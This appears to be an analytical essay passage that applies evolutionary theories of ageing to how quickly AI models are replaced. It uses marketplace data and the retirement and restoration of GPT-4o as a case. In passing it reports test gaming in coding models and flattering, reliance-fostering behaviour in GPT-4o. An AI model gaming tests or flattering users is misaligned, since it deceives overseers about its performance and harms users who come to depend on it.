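In the earlier example, a trait added 4 points of adoption at month 1 and removed 10 at month 12, and selection favoured it when developers replaced 10 per cent of models a month. If they replace 5 per cent, the weighted gain is 3.8 and the weighted loss is 5.4, so selection opposes the trait. At 20 per cent, the gain is 3.2 and the loss is 0.7, because about 7 models in 100 are still in service when the cost arrives. The weighted gain and loss are equal when developers replace about 8 per cent of models a month.

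A growing market adds a second discount. If each point of adoption stands for a fixed number of customers, the weight on an effect at month t is

exp(−(r + m)t)

where m is the monthly replacement rate and r the monthly growth rate. Only the sum of the two rates matters. Faster replacement therefore favours traits with late costs only if growth doesn't slow down by the same amount.

| Replacement m | Growth r | Sum | Weighted gain | Weighted loss | Selection |
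|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 7% | 3.7 | 4.3 | against the trait |
| 10% | −3% | 7% | 3.7 | 4.3 | against the trait |
| 10% | 2% | 12% | 3.5 | 2.4 | for the trait |

If developers retire models faster but release no more than before, the number in service grows more slowly and the weights stay the same, as in the second row. If each retirement leads to the release of a successor, growth continues and the late harm gets less weight, as in the third row.

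### The dispute over outside deaths

Biologists have argued about the same point for decades. Williams predicted that species whose adults often die from outside causes, such as predators, would evolve to age faster. This would explain why bats outlive mice of the same size. But *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence* (Dańko, Burger and colleagues, 2018) notes that tests have both supported and contradicted the prediction.

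Moorad and colleagues say the prediction is wrong. Extra deaths at all ages reduce the chance of reaching a late age, but they also slow the population's growth, which makes late offspring more valuable by exactly enough to cancel the first effect.

de Vries, Galipaud and Kokko (2023), in *Extrinsic mortality and senescence*, illustrate the cancellation with imaginary bats and mice that have five young each time they breed. A mouse has a 20 per cent chance of surviving to breed and the same chance of surviving to breed again. A bat's chances are 60 per cent. The ability to breed twice raises a mouse's expected lifetime offspring by 20 per cent and a bat's by 60 per cent, so selection for a longer life might seem stronger in bats. But the bat population grows three times as fast, so a year's delay costs a bat's offspring three times as much of their share of the future population. Breeding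 twice improves the growth rate by 17 per cent in both species.

No population can triple every year for long, and critics of Moorad and colleagues think that what stops the growth is crucial. Day and Abrams, in *Density Dependence, Senescence, and Williams' Hypothesis*, agree that the effects cancel in a freely growing population. They argue that Williams was right if crowding limits growth only by reducing fertility, and wrong if crowding limits it only by killing animals of all ages equally.

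Their simplest model has animals that produce one offspring at age 1 and nine at age 2. A newborn reaches age 1 with probability x, and a one-year-old reaches age 2 with probability 1 − x, so better early survival means worse late survival. Outside causes of death multiply both probabilities by p. In a growing population, the best value of x is 0.6 whatever the value of p. If crowding instead reduces fertility at both ages until growth stops, selection favours the x that gives the most lifetime offspring:

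x = 1/2 + 1/(18p)

This rises from 0.56 to 0.61 as p falls from 0.9 to 0.5. More deaths from outside causes therefore favour early survival at the expense of late survival, as Williams predicted.

de Vries and colleagues simulated ten kinds of crowding, with a type that never ages competing against one that ages but breeds faster. The results fell into three groups.

| What crowding reduces | Effect of more outside deaths |
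|---|---|
| Survival at every age | None |
| Survival of adults only | Favours slower ageing |
| Births, or the young's chances of finding a place | Favours faster ageing |

The surprising middle result occurs because when outside causes kill more animals of all ages, the population becomes less crowded, which helps old animals most because crowding was killing them in particular. In real cases, opossums age more slowly on an island with few predators than on the mainland, but guppies age more slowly when they face more predators. *The pace and shape of ant ageing*, a later review, likewise concludes that the effect can go in either direction in crowded populations.

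Moorad and colleagues object that real populations keep growing and shrinking, so a model that fixes growth at zero may be misleading. Both sides agree that the force of selection falls with age, but they disagree about whether deaths from outside causes make it fall faster. For AI, the equivalent question is whether we can predict more late harm just because AI models are replaced faster.

### Is the AI market crowded?

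Crowding can weaken antagonistic pleiotropy without eliminating it. In *Life History Evolution in the Context of K Selection*, Mitteldorf compared an imaginary population that never ages with one that has 10 per cent more offspring but whose death rate rises exponentially after maturity. In a freely growing population, the extra fertility offset about a 35-fold rise over the average lifetime of an uncrowded animal that doesn't age. In a crowded population, it offset only a 2.6-fold rise. Mitteldorf's exponents for these rises are 3.56 and 0.94, so antagonistic pleiotropy was about a quarter as effective in the crowded population.

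This single worked example assumes that crowding multiplies each animal's existing death rate, so old animals suffer most. Mitteldorf also shows that if crowding adds the same risk at every age, the result is the same for growing and crowded populations. The figure of a quarter therefore doesn't apply generally, but traits that do harm late may well do better while a market is expanding than after it has filled up.

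Crowding in the AI market seems to affect both old models and newcomers. OpenAI retires "older models with limited usage" (*Model Release Notes*). Newcomers also struggle. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that the ten biggest model versions on one large marketplace take 88 per cent of paid revenue in a typical week.

The exact cancellation also requires deaths from outside causes to be equally likely at every age, but competition from newer models hurts older models most. A burst of new releases therefore directly reduces the weight on late effects. Random losses, such as models that disappear because their developer goes bankrupt, might increase that weight by leaving the surviving old models with less competition.

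### How long models stay in service

Zhang and colleagues tracked models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models and can switch between them by changing one line of code. A leading version's share of revenue halves within 12 weeks of its launch period, and about 4 per cent of that share is left after a year. Newer versions from rival companies take four-fifths of the lost share.

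The rate varies with what customers use the models for. Suppose a trait raises a model's usage by 4 per cent at month 1 and lowers it by 10 per cent at month 12. The table weights each effect by how much of its original share the model still has at that point.

| Use | Share halves in | Weighted gain | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 9 weeks | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| All uses, by revenue | 12 weeks | 3.1 | 0.5 |
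| Role-play | 7 months | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Translation | No decline | 4.0 | 10.0 |

On these figures, selection would favour the trait strongly in programming and slightly in role-play, and oppose it in translation. Selection against late harms should therefore be weakest in coding models. Developers have also found the most test gaming in these models, though nobody has shown that rapid turnover is the reason.

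These weights include the growth of the market, which was about twelvefold over a typical version's first year. In biology, discounting later offspring for population growth makes sense because early offspring go on to have offspring. Early customers deserve the same extra weight only if they help bring in later ones, perhaps by recommending the model or by paying for its successor. If growth comes from elsewhere, actual revenue is the better guide. A leading version that is still on sale after a year earns only about 8 per cent less on OpenRouter than at the start, so selection would oppose the trait. But OpenRouter has grown faster than the largest developers. At their growth rate, the version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 per cent, giving a weighted loss of 2.2 to 3.3 against a gain of about 3.6, so selection would favour the trait. The direction of selection therefore depends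 on how much early sales contribute to later ones, which the marketplace data can't show.

The result also changes if the developer, rather than a single version, is treated as the bearer of the trait. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries forward into its next models loses about 40 to 50 per cent of its value a year, far less than a single version loses. If a developer's reputation fades at a similar rate, the weighted gain is 3.8 and the weighted loss is 5.0 to 6.1, so the trait harms the developer even though it helps each version.

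Estimates of how long models remain available differ. *When the Model Retires* (2026) cites trackers that put the typical lifecycle at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24 months. Zhang and colleagues report a median of 16 months, with developers announcing the retirement at 11. OpenAI's shutdown schedule is closer to the 16-month figure, giving GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about 16 months each in the API (which other companies' software uses to access the models) and GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3 20 to 21 months. Models can leave ChatGPT much sooner. GPT-5.1 was available there for about four months, until 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A harm that takes a year to appear may therefore emerge after a model has left ChatGPT but while other companies' products still depend on it.

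### Harms that arrive with use, and repairs

A model's weights don't deteriorate, so when a late loss comes depends on when people discover the flaw, and they discover it sooner in a popular model. If a trait doubled a model's use, and discovery required a fixed number of conversations, the loss would come at month 6 instead of month 12. At 10 per cent monthly replacement, this would raise the weighted loss from 2.8 to 5.3, more than the gain of 3.6. Williams's bone gene is different because calcium builds up in a carrier's arteries at the same age however many other carriers there are.

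A developer can also repair a model in service, as OpenAI did after the April 2025 update, whereas an animal can't go back to an earlier set of genes. But the prospect of repair can make a risky trait more attractive at the start. If a patch halves the late loss in the original example, the weighted loss at 5 per cent monthly replacement falls from 5.4 to 2.7. That is below the gain of 3.8, so selection favours the trait instead of opposing it.

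OpenAI says that some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated computing capacity. For other customers, any versions they have fine-tuned shut down along with the original model, whereas animals' offspring normally outlive their parents.

### Costs that outlive the model

In Williams's theory, a harm that would occur after an animal's death doesn't affect its fitness unless it hurts the animal's offspring, but an AI model can still harm its developer after being withdrawn. The eight states that complained of flattery sued OpenAI eight months after the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Customers who feel misled may also distrust the company's next model. If a developer trains a new model on an old one's answers, or on users' ratings of them, the new model may inherit both the trait and the later harm.

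Williams's first condition for ageing was a body that parents need to reproduce but don't pass on to their offspring. He expected ageing wherever such a body had evolved and nowhere else. Single-celled organisms that reproduce by dividing should therefore have lineages that can continue indefinitely, and some do. Williams applied the condition even to a flatworm that splits in two, because one end can count as the parent and the other as its offspring.

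If a developer builds a new model from an old one's weights, the weights that serve customers are also the ones the new model inherits. This resembles a dividing cell, which Williams did not expect to age. If the developer instead trains a new network from scratch with the same recipe, the old weights are more like a discarded body and the recipe is more like the germ line. Zhang and colleagues' contrast between short-lived versions and longer-lasting capability fits this second case. But the separation between body and germ line is incomplete, since developers revise the recipe in response to how customers treat the current model.

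### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, the longest run of any model since the original, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). That run ended on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. According to that day's release notes, quoted in a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), GPT-4o was among the models to be retired, and old conversations would open in GPT-5.

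Users protested at once. The next day Sam Altman wrote, in a post Willison also reproduced, that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o and that OpenAI would "watch usage" when deciding how long to keep offering it. On 12 August he announced that the model was back for all paying customers, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) and VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported. He promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

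OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. The share among people who had the choice must have been higher, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. Business and education customers could use it in their custom chatbots until 3 April. Two dated versions remain in the API, and OpenAI plans to shut them down on 14 January 2027.

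The protest therefore gave GPT-4o about six more months in ChatGPT, and the trait that helped it survive may also have done harm. OpenAI said that some subscribers wanted the model back for its "conversational style and warmth", and that others needed time to move their work. Wu notes that the company had also presented GPT-5 as an improvement because it reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. One critic, cited in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, saw the protest itself as evidence of the problem, because the model pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement.

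Users protested for practical reasons as well as out of attachment. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest and found signs of attachment in 402 (27 per cent). Other users complained that they had spent months fitting GPT-4o into their work and had lost it without warning. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the protest was grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities, but this doesn't fit people whose businesses relied on the model. The posts also came from a protest hashtag, so they can't show what most users wanted.

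If warmth did help to save GPT-4o, the timing of that benefit doesn't fit Williams's theory. Attachment to a chatbot can grow with use, so warmth may have brought its largest reward late, when OpenAI tried to retire the model. Staying in service longer also gave any late harm more time to affect GPT-4o itself. OpenAI reduced that risk without withdrawing the model. According to Wu, in September 2025 it began switching some sensitive or emotional conversations to another model partway through, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o.

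Some of what appealed to people about GPT-4o carried over to later models. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendlier tone and adjust the chatbot's warmth. That counts as reproductive success if fitness includes serving as a basis for later models. However, GPT-5.1 stayed in ChatGPT for less time than the extra time GPT-4o gained from the protest.
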